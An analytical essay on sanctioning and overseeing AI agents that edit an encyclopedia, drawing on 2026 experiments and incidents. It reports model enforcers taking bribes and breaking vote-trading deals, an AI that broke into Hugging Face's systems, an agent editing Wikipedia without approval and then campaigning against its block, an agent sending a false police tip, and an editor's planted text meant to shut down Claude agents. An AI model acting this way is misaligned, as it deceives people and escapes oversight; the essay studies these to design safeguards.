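Penalties that rely on the operator are often too slow. Suppose the encyclopedia sends a warning at midnight and the hotel manager reads it at eight. An agent making twenty edits a minute will have made 9,600 more by then. Software therefore has to slow or pause the agent first, and people can decide on lasting penalties afterwards.

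### How language models use sanctions

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, people spent their own money to punish free riders, and contributions rose. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models would do the same in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), and whether they would choose to join a group where others could punish them.

Seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend further tokens on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three. The prompts explained the rules but didn't specify a goal.

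The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment. A free rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Participants | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Close to 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
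| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and three of them often free-rode. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments.

Punishment also reduced earnings when models used it. At the high reasoning setting, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. It should have earned about 47.5 from contributions alone. Rewards only move tokens between members, so punishment probably caused most of the loss.

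These results come from early 2025, and the experimenters ran o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini only once each. They also shuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

Later work makes the contrast between reasoning and other models less clear. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested usually defected in one-round games even without reasoning. Those games had no punishment, however, so they did not directly repeat the earlier work.

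Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open models in nearly the same public goods game that Fehr and Gächter used. Adding the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of the amount each agent could contribute. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

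The contrast with people may exist partly because four of the models, even without punishment, were already contributing at least 97% of their tokens in the last round, so they had almost no room to improve. The models were also sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt. In a prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

Punishment may backfire because it targets the wrong participants. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes models that punished high contributors. Where this pattern was strongest, it was already present in the first round, before there was any punishment to retaliate against. The paper treats this as a secondary observation that needs replication, but the finding is consistent with Bin Tareaf's results.

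Agents seem to respond better to sanctions that they don't administer themselves. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models ran competing firms, which could raise profits by tacitly dividing the market between them. In some runs, the models' prompts contained a ban on collusion. In others, software compared the market's public results with a published list of offences and applied the listed sanctions automatically.

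Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs with no rules and 5.6% of the 90 runs with automatic sanctions. A written ban alone made no reliable difference. A profit-seeking agent can therefore respond to a penalty it doesn't feel, as long as the penalty reduces its profit. The encyclopedia should publish its sanctions and apply them itself instead of letting agents fine one another.

### A ladder of sanctions

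Ostrom included graduated sanctions in her principles for lasting commons, though later cases supported them less than most of the others. Ng and Shen (2026) tested such sanctions on language models in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 produced and traded goods for 200 rounds, and any trader could take a partner's goods without delivering its own.

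Under the ladder, an offender received a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then a three-round suspension. Two clean rounds moved it back down the ladder. The experimenters gradually added 16 simple programs that always cheated. The table shows the average honest trader's total earnings.

| Arrangement | Honest trader's total |
|---|---|
| A mediator carries out the trade when both sides agree to use it | 1,556 |
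| Warning, fines and suspension | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Formal complaints, with a fee and a fine for false ones | 852 |
| Traders pay to punish one another | 685 |

The ladder made no difference in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived. In the last 50, it raised honest traders' earnings from 283 to 319. Warnings and fines couldn't have changed programs that always cheat, so the benefit probably came from suspending them. Each arrangement had only one run, so the small gap between the ladder and messages alone could be due to chance.

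Two of the ladder's four triggers also had nothing to do with cheating. They penalised traders for producing too little or completing too few trades, which could happen to an honest trader whom others avoided. The encyclopedia's ladder should respond only to confirmed violations. It could look like this:

| Step | What it does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Shows the operator which sentence failed and why | Fewer of Wiki Education's participants than expected added AI text after alerts began, but there was no comparison group |
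| Rate limit | Reduces damage and gives reviewers time to catch up | Follows from the arithmetic of review, whatever the agent's motives |
| Review before publication | Keeps the violations that reviewers catch away from readers | Preventing cheating worked best for Ng and Shen, though their mediator was free, instant and never wrong |
| Suspension | Stops the agent while its operator fixes it | A small benefit in the same experiment, once cheats were present |
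| Removal | Ends the account's access | In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, verifying reports first made removal more selective |
| Forfeited deposit | Takes money from the operator | Contracts with payments worked best for Tewolde and colleagues, but with perfect detection |

None of these experiments compared escalating penalties with a single fixed penalty, so the case for escalation rests mainly on how it handles mistakes. A warning is enough for an operator who wants to follow the rules and didn't know that the agent was misreading sources. Starting with a warning also limits the harm when the checkers are wrong.

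Under a ladder of penalties, the first violation has almost no consequences. An operator who needs only one misleading paragraph, during one holiday season, loses nothing by receiving a warning. Serious or plainly deliberate violations should therefore skip the early steps. The encyclopedia should also take part of the deposit for each confirmed violation, instead of waiting until it has tried every other penalty.

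Counting violations without adjusting for how much an agent edits would be unfair to busy agents. Under the earlier two-stage check, a compliant edit has a 0.25% chance of a mistaken penalty. If the library's agent makes 1,000 edits a month and never breaks a rule, it will still receive about 2.5 penalties in that time. A ladder that moved up one step with each penalty would remove the agent after two months.

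A threshold based on the share of edits would avoid this. Suppose an agent moves up only if checkers confirm at least ten violations in its latest 1,000 edits. If the errors are independent, the library's agent would have about a 0.03% chance of reaching ten by mistake. An agent that broke a rule in a tenth of its edits would have about 83 confirmed violations.

### Kolt's objection

In *Governing AI Agents* (*Notre Dame Law Review*, 2026), the legal scholar Kolt questions whether the tools people use to control human agents can govern artificial ones. People offer those who act for them incentives beforehand, monitor their work, and impose consequences if it goes wrong.

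Incentives work on human agents because people want money and fear losing it. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers might be able to build agents that do care, but an agent that valued its own wealth would have interests that conflicted with its client's. Preventing such conflicts is a central purpose of the law of agency.

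Incentives may also address the wrong problem. An AI agent often does a job badly because it lacks competence, not because it lacks motivation as a disloyal employee does. If the library's agent copies 8,142 from a table as 8,412, fining it won't make it read tables more accurately.

Monitoring has to keep up with agents that work faster than people and sometimes act in ways people can't readily interpret. Using other agents as monitors helps with speed, but Kolt notes that they have the same vulnerabilities as the agents they monitor. Enforcement is difficult because agents don't fear prison or disgrace, and shutting one down may be costly if a business depends on it. An agent built to value its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

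The argument about motivation is weaker for agents that follow a stated goal. The firms in *Institutional AI* responded to sanctions without any sign that they cared about money for its own sake. Kolt also cites Lemley and Casey's point that deterrence works on a robot only if its program counts the penalty as a loss. An operator can make a language model do this by adding a sentence to its instructions, but then the operator has to be motivated to add it.

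The argument about competence is stronger, and it supports mid-level penalties such as rate limits and review before publication, which reduce the harm from incompetent agents as well as dishonest ones. A fine helps only if it leads the operator to repair the agent or stop using it.

Kolt mainly discusses how to make agents serve their clients and society well. The encyclopedia has the narrower aim of keeping bad edits out and making them unprofitable for the hotel company, so it doesn't need the company's agent to be loyal to it.

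### Making someone answer for the agent

Kolt's proposals include holding the people and companies behind an agent liable. Deciding who should pay is difficult because one company may develop the model, another build the agent and a third use it. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

This avoids a problem with the traditional rules, which make a client less likely to be liable for an agent that acts independently. Applied to AI, those rules would reward operators for supervising their agents less. In the encyclopedia example, Kolt's test suggests holding the hotel company liable if it wrote a misleading instruction, and the agent service liable if its software invented sources for every customer.

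Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for most bad edits, so a deposit is more practical. With the two-stage check, taking 12.4 from the deposit for each confirmed violation deters an operator who would gain 10. The library would lose about 31 a month to mistaken penalties on 1,000 honest edits, which may be more than a small library can afford. The encyclopedia should therefore refund a penalty quickly when the operator shows that the source supports the text.

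A deposit can also stop a fast agent before it makes many bad edits. Suppose an agent has a deposit of 500, and the software sets aside 12.4 for every flagged edit until a volunteer reviews it. The agent has to stop once 40 flags are waiting for review. A malfunctioning agent that got every edit wrong would reach that point after about 45 edits, which would take a little over two minutes at twenty edits a minute. The library's agent could make about 800 correct edits before mistaken flags stopped it, even if nobody reviewed any of the flags.

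Insurance could cover losses larger than the deposit, such as the cost of repairing thousands of articles. An insurer would have a reason to inspect an agent before covering it and to charge careless operators more. But if the insurer also paid the ordinary penalties, and the premium didn't depend on the operator's record, violations would cost the operator nothing. The operator should therefore pay the first 12.4 of each penalty itself.

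Developers could instead train agents to refuse instructions that break the law or a site's rules. This would work on an agent with no memory or money, and every copy would have the same training. Adding rules to a prompt would not be enough, since the written ban in *Institutional AI* had no reliable effect. The encyclopedia couldn't stop an operator from choosing a model that refuses less often, and most of its rules aren't laws.

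Codreanu argues that stable cooperation needs a third party besides the user and the AI, namely an institution that sets rules, monitors conduct and arranges repairs. The main task of this "User–AI–Institution" structure is to share out the risk that remains after everyone has taken precautions. Relying on an AI system is worthwhile for a user only if

value of its contribution − cost of using it − remaining liability > 0

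Suppose the library's agent does work worth 100 a month, supervising it costs 30, and its mistakes cost the library 80. The library loses 10 a month and should stop using the agent. If the institution makes the developer pay half the cost of mistakes, the library gains 30 a month and has a reason to keep using it.

However, sharing the cost doesn't reduce it. The developer now loses 40, so the library and the developer together still lose 10. Sharing creates value only if it leads someone to reduce the mistakes. If the developer cuts them by three-quarters, the two together gain 50. The share of liability should therefore depend on who can prevent errors, as Kolt proposes, and not just on what would make users willing to take part.

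Codreanu uses the term "structural defectors" for companies that deploy AI without proper oversight and leave users with the risk. The proposal includes permanent logs, a clear route for disputes, and graduated sanctions for repeated misuse or negligent configuration. Codreanu acknowledges that the system still needs testing in real deployments and that many organisations may lack the capacity to run it.

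### Operator liability in late 2026

The law already holds some users responsible for what their AI systems produce. Codreanu gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer faced consequences for relying on material that a language model had invented.

The general legal position is less settled. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, makes a client liable for harm that an agent causes while acting within its authority, and for harm from the client's own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Under comparable rules for AI, the hotel company could be liable for telling its agent to remove the sewage spill, or for failing to supervise an agent that removed it unprompted.

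The *Restatement* was written for agents that are legal persons, so Kolt uses it as a guide, not as law that already applies to AI. The *Restatement* also limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may leave operators liable for too little of the harm when their agents are hard to predict. The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring and, in some contexts, human oversight, but these duties don't by themselves determine who compensates the people an agent harms.

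A California lawsuit may clarify what developers owe the public. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July incident in which the company's AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

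Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and accuses it of misleading people about safety. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

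The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. Even a win for California would leave many questions unresolved for an encyclopedia. OpenAI both developed and ran the system, so the court doesn't have to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator such as the hotel company. A public nuisance claim about a company's general practices is also very different from a claim over one misleading paragraph.

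Making a company give up its profits from a violation deters it only if it expects to be caught every time. If checkers catch four violations in five, the company keeps its profits from the fifth. A court order to change the company's practices doesn't have this weakness, provided someone checks that the company obeys.

### Penalising people by mistake

Heavy penalties are easier to justify for agents than for people. A paused agent can resume later with only time lost, whereas a person wrongly accused of cheating may be humiliated and leave for good.

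Small error rates add up for people too. If the history teacher makes 20 careful edits a month, each with a 0.25% chance of a mistaken penalty, she has about a 45% chance of receiving at least one within a year. If the penalty is a polite request to point out the supporting passage, she can answer it in a few minutes. If it is a month's suspension, the encyclopedia risks mistakenly driving away nearly half of its most careful volunteers.

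How sure the encyclopedia should be before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost. If a penalty prevents harm *B* when the accused broke a rule and causes harm *C* when they didn't, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of guilt is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

The table uses invented costs for the teacher. In the earlier example, 27% of the verifier's flags and 87% of the violations confirmed by a volunteer were correct.

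| Penalty | Harm prevented if guilty | Harm caused if innocent | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one edit for a day | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Suspend for a month | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Remove permanently | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The verifier's flag is enough to hold an edit. A suspension requires a volunteer to confirm the violation, and removal requires more evidence than one confirmed violation. Mistakenly suspending an agent usually does less harm than mistakenly suspending a person, so the encyclopedia can suspend an agent on weaker evidence. The exception is an agent that people depend on, such as one that a blind editor uses to write or a shared service with thousands of honest customers.

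The encyclopedia could also give anyone who edits rarely no more than a warning until they have three confirmed violations within a year. This would reduce the teacher's risk of a mistaken suspension from 45% to about 2%. Dishonest participants could commit two violations and receive at most warnings, but they could do little damage at 20 edits a month.

This protection should depend on how much an account edits, not on whether its owner claims to be human. Otherwise, the hotel company would have a reason to pass its agent off as a person. The encyclopedia should also count violations per operator, since the company could otherwise spread its edits over many accounts that each edit little. Anyone facing suspension or removal should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

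## Keeping the enforcers honest

Someone may try to bribe whoever hears an appeal. A moderator could take money to overlook the deletion of information about the sewage spill, and a monitoring agent could be lenient with an operator that offers it something it values. An industry can also capture its enforcers, so that they serve the participants they are supposed to check. This could happen if most moderators were resort employees. Even honest enforcers misread sources or punish too harshly.

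The earlier public goods example shows how a bribe can benefit both sides. The hotel company gains 6 by keeping its ten hours. An enforcer who is one of the other three participants loses only 4 (10 × 0.4). Any payment between 4 and 6 leaves both of them better off, while the other two participants lose 4 each. In general, a free rider and an enforcer can both profit whenever *a*, the value of one contributed hour to each participant, is below 0.5. If an hour of editing helps thousands of people slightly, *a* is tiny, so a bribe could benefit both sides in almost any violation.

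### Paying the leader

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested whether language models would make such deals. The study ran 4,320 games of 15 rounds, each with five players running on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pool. Each contributed point returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the game. One player, the leader, then saw all the contributions and could fine the other four. Fined points disappeared, so leaders gained nothing directly from fines.

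In a third of the games, players could do nothing else. In another third, they could also offer each other points, with a private note. The leader could accept points and still fine the player who had offered them. In the remaining games, a scripted player contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Half the games of each kind disclosed everyone's past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines.

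The prompts told every player to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders had no other goal, some also had to maximise the group's earnings, and some had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders much less if they offered to pay. Without disclosure, self-interested leaders fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered nothing and 1.8 if they offered a payment. The corresponding averages were 2.1 and 0.4 for leaders with both goals, and 2.3 and 0.7 for leaders who had to put the group first.

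A member who contributes all 10 points gets back 0.5 for each, a net loss of 5. A fine of 7.7 therefore makes free riding unprofitable, but a member who pays a one-point bribe and is fined 1.8 loses only 2.8, so free riding remains profitable. The leaders with group goals fined free riders too little to deter them even when nobody paid a bribe.

Accepting one point was a bad deal for the leaders too, because at the same return, a leader loses 5 points when a member withholds 10. Enforcers can be corrupted even by a bribe worth less than what they lose.

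Without disclosure, members who offered a payment and escaped a fine kept offering payments and free riding in 75% to 83% of cases. When leaders declined an offer, the member who made it contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round.

The table shows how payments and disclosure changed group earnings. A dash means that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

| Model and leader's goal | Allowing payments, no disclosure | Allowing payments, with disclosure | Adding disclosure when payments are allowed | Adding disclosure with the scripted player |
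|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, own earnings | −8.4% | −20.2% | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| GPT, own and group | −5.9% | −11.4% | – | −12.4% |
| GPT, group first | −5.5% | −8.4% | – | – |
| Claude, own earnings | −11.5% | −6.6% | – | −4.5% |
| Claude, own and group | – | – | – | −6.1% |
| Claude, group first | – | – | +9.1% | −8.6% |

With this many comparisons, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The leaders also had to maximise their own earnings in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how a leader would behave if told only to enforce the rules and refuse payments.

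### Punishing too much or too little

Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever offered their leaders anything, but allowing payments still led self-interested leaders to increase their fines by 26% without disclosure and 35% with it. Contributions fell by 16% and 12% respectively, so the group lost more points to fines and got less from the pool.

A fine benefits the group only if it raises contributions enough to make up for the points it destroys. With five players and a return of 0.5, each contributed point produces 2.5 points, a net gain of 1.5. A fine of 6 therefore has to raise contributions by at least 4 points, or by at least 12 if the return is 0.3. Fines could never change the scripted player's behaviour, which is another reason to suspend agents that don't respond to them.

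Too little punishment also lowers group earnings. In the games without payments or disclosure, groups under Claude's self-interested leaders earned an average of 83 points a round, compared with 50 if nobody had contributed. Groups whose leaders had to put the group first earned only 66, because members contributed 2.1 points each instead of 6.2. These leaders may have been too reluctant to punish because a fine lowers group earnings immediately, while any benefit comes later. Telling leaders to put the group first is therefore a poor substitute for a published scale of penalties.

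The encyclopedia can reduce the cost of punishment by spending forfeited deposits on more checking. The money shouldn't go to the checker who imposed the penalty, since that would reward harshness.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosure, a common remedy for corruption, often made things worse in these games. In GPT groups where payments were possible, offers to leaders at least tripled after disclosure, and leaders imposed 20% to 64% less in fines. With the scripted player present, disclosure roughly halved members' contributions under two of the three kinds of GPT leader.

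Disclosure clearly helped in one setting, where Claude leaders had to put the group first and members could make payments but rarely did. Contributions rose from 1.9 to 2.8 points and earnings by 9.1%. GPT groups also earned slightly more with disclosure when payments were impossible (98 points instead of 93 under self-interested leaders), although Baltaji and Varshney don't test that difference. The harm therefore seems to come from publicising misconduct that goes uncorrected, and probably not from openness itself.

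Members who saw a leader take a bribe couldn't replace the leader, reverse the decision or exclude the free rider. They could change only their own behaviour, and they could see from the record that others were withholding contributions and that a small payment bought leniency. Claude members contributed less under two kinds of leader after disclosure revealed the scripted player, although they hadn't taken up bribery themselves. The games disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

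The experiment adapts a game for human players that Muthukrishna (2018) describes in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*. Muthukrishna and three colleagues ran it in Canada with 274 participants, in groups of four to seven. A randomly chosen leader could punish each player, accept that player's payment or do nothing, so a leader who accepted a player's payment could not also punish that player. Each contributed point returned 0.3 or 0.6 points to every player, and strong leaders could punish three times as heavily as weak ones.

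Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25%, or about 1.4 points out of the 10 each player received. Strong leaders were about twice as likely as weak ones to accept bribes. The table shows the effects on contributions, converted to points from the published estimates.

| Leader and return | Allowing bribes | Then disclosing only the leader's contribution | Then disclosing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
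| Weak, 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | No change |
| Strong, 0.3 | −1.7 | No change | +1.5 |
| Weak, 0.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 (uncertain) | +0.8 |
| Strong, 0.6 | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Full disclosure recovered most of the loss when returns were low and leaders were strong, but had no effect when leaders were weak. Muthukrishna explains that transparency reveals what people do, which improves behaviour only if they already disapprove of corruption. Where contributing brings low returns and leaders can't punish effectively, people instead learn from it what a bribe costs.

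Bribery also lowered contributions at a return of 0.6, even though, by the earlier arithmetic, no bribe at that return could leave both sides better off than a full contribution would. Material gain therefore doesn't fully explain what people did. Baltaji and Varshney also varied their leaders' power, but they averaged their main results over it, so they don't show whether stronger leaders would make disclosure more useful among language models.

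The encyclopedia should publish a violation with its correction where it can. If a moderator has ignored fifty misleading paragraphs, editors need a way to reopen those cases as soon as they find out.

### Limiting what an enforcer can sell

A corrupt official can demand money from honest people as well as sell leniency to dishonest ones. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) ran a public goods game in which an official could punish citizens and, in some versions, take bribes. Bribery damaged cooperation only when the official could punish people who had contributed a lot. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which the damage similarly depends on how readily cooperators and free riders each pay bribes.

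The encyclopedia could protect honest editors by requiring every penalty to cite a particular edit, the rule it broke and the passage that proves it. Its software could reject penalties that lack any of these. A moderator could still ignore the hotel company's violations, but would find it harder to threaten the history teacher.

Enforcers should also have as little stake as possible in the cases they decide. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one of four agents extra power over a shared resource. A "boss" acted last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had to keep to the same limit as them. A "king" also acted last and could take everything that remained. In five runs of each game, GPT-5 always preserved the resource under a boss and never under a king. Across six models, the resource's survival rate was on average 53% lower with a boss than among equals, and 77%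 lower with a king.

These agents took resources and didn't punish anyone, so the result bears only indirectly on enforcement. It does suggest that a hard limit on power can work where restraint fails. A resort's agent shouldn't check articles about resorts, and no single moderator should be able to remove an unlimited number of accounts.

Closing the payment channel is simpler still, since GPT groups earned more without it under every kind of leader. If checkers see only the edit and its source, nobody can send them a private offer. This also prevents bias against agents. The encyclopedia can't stop someone from paying a human moderator elsewhere, but it can assign cases at random so that the company doesn't know in advance whom to pay.

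### Electing and rotating enforcers

Elections are one way to make enforcers answer to users, as monitors tended to do in the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied. Language-model agents can vote sensibly when the candidates differ. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of 8 or 20 agents harvest a shared resource for up to six cycles. In some groups, four candidates whose attitudes ranged from competitive to altruistic proposed harvesting policies before each cycle, and the other agents voted.

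Groups with elected leaders earned 55% more than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. They also earned 17% more and survived 35% longer than groups with a fixed leader. Voters strongly favoured candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

Elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader. In one set of runs with GPT-4o, groups with elected leaders earned an average of 179, compared with 101 under a fixed competitive leader and 221 under a fixed leader who cared about the group. An encyclopedia that already has an excellent moderator might lose something by holding elections, but no one can be sure in advance who will be excellent. The leaders in these runs only set policy and reported on harvests. They couldn't fine anyone, so the study doesn't show whether elections prevent bribery.

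Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied elected managers who could punish and reward. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds and voted on the manager every five rounds. Groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Groups with a mix of models replaced theirs in 4 of 48, with Claude and Grok agents replacing each other. Incumbents often won because the opposition split its vote among several challengers.

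Low turnover isn't necessarily a failure, because voters may have had little to gain from a change. In a group running on one model, every challenger is a copy of the incumbent, and the mixed groups with elected managers were already contributing in at least 99% of cases. Still, the encyclopedia shouldn't assume that agents will vote out a bad moderator. A ranked ballot would make it harder for a candidate to win when the majority opposes them but splits its vote.

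Paying managers made the elections more corrupt. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, five of the six models tried to trade favours for votes, compared with two when it was unpaid. The models honoured only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace. A secret ballot would make such deals even less reliable, since nobody could confirm how a voter had voted. Here too, the encyclopedia should count operators instead of accounts.

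An agent's good record as a participant was a weak guide to how well it managed others. GPT-4o contributed in almost every round when there was no manager but wasn't among the best elected managers. Grok free-rode in 84% of cases without a manager but managed other agents well. Candidates for moderator should therefore judge some practice cases before they get any power.

The evidence for rotating enforcers is weaker. Fixed managers produced the most cooperation, followed by elected managers and then managers who changed every round. Each setup had only five runs, so small differences are unreliable. In the human bribery game, a new leader was also picked at random every round, and bribery still took hold. Terms of several months would give moderators time to learn the job while limiting how long a corrupt one could stay.

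Agents can also propose and vote on the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery where this raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support everyone. Self-government can help a group use its resources well, but it can't make up for a shortage, such as having too few volunteers to check edits.

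### Requiring several checkers to agree

Adding checkers can make corruption easier or harder, depending on what each checker can do alone. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a framework for analysing who controls what in agent systems, distinguishes replicating authority, which lets more agents act alone, from separating it, which requires several to act together.

Suppose the hotel company has a 10% chance of buying any given checker. If either of two checkers can remove a rival alone, the company has a 19% chance of getting a rival removed. If both have to agree, that chance falls to 1%, but the company now has a 19% chance of escaping its own penalties, because buying either checker is enough to block them. With three checkers and a majority vote, it has a 2.8% chance of getting a rival removed and the same chance of escaping a penalty. Serious cases should therefore go to panels of at least three.

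These figures assume that the checkers are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges provided only as much independent information as 2.18 judges. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. A unanimous panel of models can therefore be wrong, which strengthens the case for including people.

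### Appeals and published reasons

Participants who are wrongly penalised have good reason to appeal, so appeals direct reviewers' time towards likely mistakes. The earlier two-stage check produces about 16 deserved penalties and 2.5 mistaken ones per 1,000 edits. If everyone penalised appeals to another reader who is as accurate as the volunteer in that check and makes independent errors, about 15 deserved penalties and 0.1 mistaken ones remain. At ten minutes each, the appeals take about three hours.

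If a hotel company pays a moderator to be lenient, the right of the accused to appeal can't correct the decision, because the company won't contest a ruling in its favour. Other editors therefore need the right to ask for a second opinion when a moderator dismisses a case, though people who file false reports would abuse that right if it were unlimited.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed design for economies of AI agents, leaves adjudication to people. People also set the limits that trigger a freeze and the rules for updating reputations, so agents can't rewrite the standards that apply to them. If the human adjudicators fail to act, software can still halt a suspect agent. Allowing that halt is a sensible default for agents that might do serious damage. But if the history teacher's appeal is still waiting after a week, the encyclopedia should lift her suspension so that she isn't punished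 without a decision.

Moderators should have to publish a reason for each penalty so that an appeal can test it. In one experiment, Seyedin and colleagues compared managers whose punishments and reasons everyone could see with managers who punished anonymously and gave no reason. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke their stated promises about contributions under the open system, but they broke them in 2% to 4.3% of messages when punishment was anonymous. Qwen broke about 21% under both systems. These differences are small, come from only a few runs, and concern the members' honesty, not the managers'. Still, they show that good conduct can accompany public enforcement with stated reasons.

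### Auditing the auditors

Bribery can be hard to detect from a single decision, since an honest checker may miss a violation too. Baltaji and Varshney found the leniency by comparing the fines of members who had contributed the same amount, some of whom had offered to pay and some of whom had not. The encyclopedia's auditors could likewise compare how a moderator treats similar violations by different operators.

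Suppose an honest checker misses 10% of all violations, while a checker paid by the hotel company ignores half of the company's. Auditors take 20 confirmed violations by the company that the checker reviewed and count how many it let through. An honest checker has about a 1% chance of missing six or more, compared with 98% for the corrupt one. If auditors test hundreds of honest checkers, a few will miss six or more by chance, so that result should lead to an investigation instead of automatic dismissal. Auditors should also count penalties for compliant edits, because otherwise a checker could pass by penalizing every edit.

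The auditors shouldn't know whose decisions they are reviewing, and they should reach their own verdict before seeing the original one. An automated auditor should run on a different model from the verifier. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which simulates corruption among agents in government roles, similarly keeps the model that scores misconduct separate from the models it assesses.

Somebody still has to oversee the auditors, and another layer of agents would need oversight too. The encyclopedia's editors could elect a small group of people for fixed terms, with access to the evidence and the power to dismiss an auditor. When an audit exposes a corrupt checker, that group should reopen the checker's earlier cases, including the ones that ended without a penalty.

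## Responding to breaches: cases from 2026

Reopening old cases only helps if somebody has found the breach, knows who committed it and can still undo the damage. Several incidents in 2026 show how hard each of these can be. The table compares five of them using the same questions.

| Case | Rule broken | Who noticed | Delay | How the operator became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist, an agent that wrote Wikipedia articles | Bots need approval | Volunteer editors | Weeks | The operator spoke to a reporter |
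| Agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki | No spam | A moderator | 9 days | Researchers traced them and OpenAI confirmed it |
| Agents on the Wikimedia Foundation's sites | Bots need approval | The foundation | Months | The foundation inferred it |
| An agent in a UK government security test | Stay within the test | A software maintainer and the testers' security team | Up to three days | The testers were running it |
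| An agent that sent the police a false tip | Tips must be genuine | Anthropic, which was running it | About two months, including reporting | Anthropic notified the police |

### A block and a public complaint

Wikipedia's editors identified TomWikiAssist as an AI agent in early March and blocked it indefinitely for running without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). They blocked it under the older bot policy because they had not yet adopted their stricter rule on text from language models. The agent conceded on its blog that it had never applied for approval and that the block was fair, but it complained that it had made accurate, properly cited edits for weeks before anyone objected.

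An advantage of requiring approval is that the block can be justified without settling whether the edits were accurate. Volunteers still have to check weeks of edits.

Editors also asked whether the agent's owner had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent said that he had, but that it chose the articles itself and published without a person's approval. The owner, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, told the news site 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to editors trying to find out who was running the agent. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, he should have told them who was running it before it made its first edit.

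One editor tried to stop the agent by posting text meant to shut down any agent running on Anthropic's Claude models. The text didn't work, and the agent wrote a post warning other agents about it. Blocking the account worked because Wikipedia's own software enforces the block.

The agent's complaints drew press coverage, but Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the posts are weak evidence that the agent had a grievance of its own. They show that a blocked agent can continue a dispute elsewhere, which gives moderators another reason to explain penalties publicly.

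### Thousands of edits on a dormant wiki

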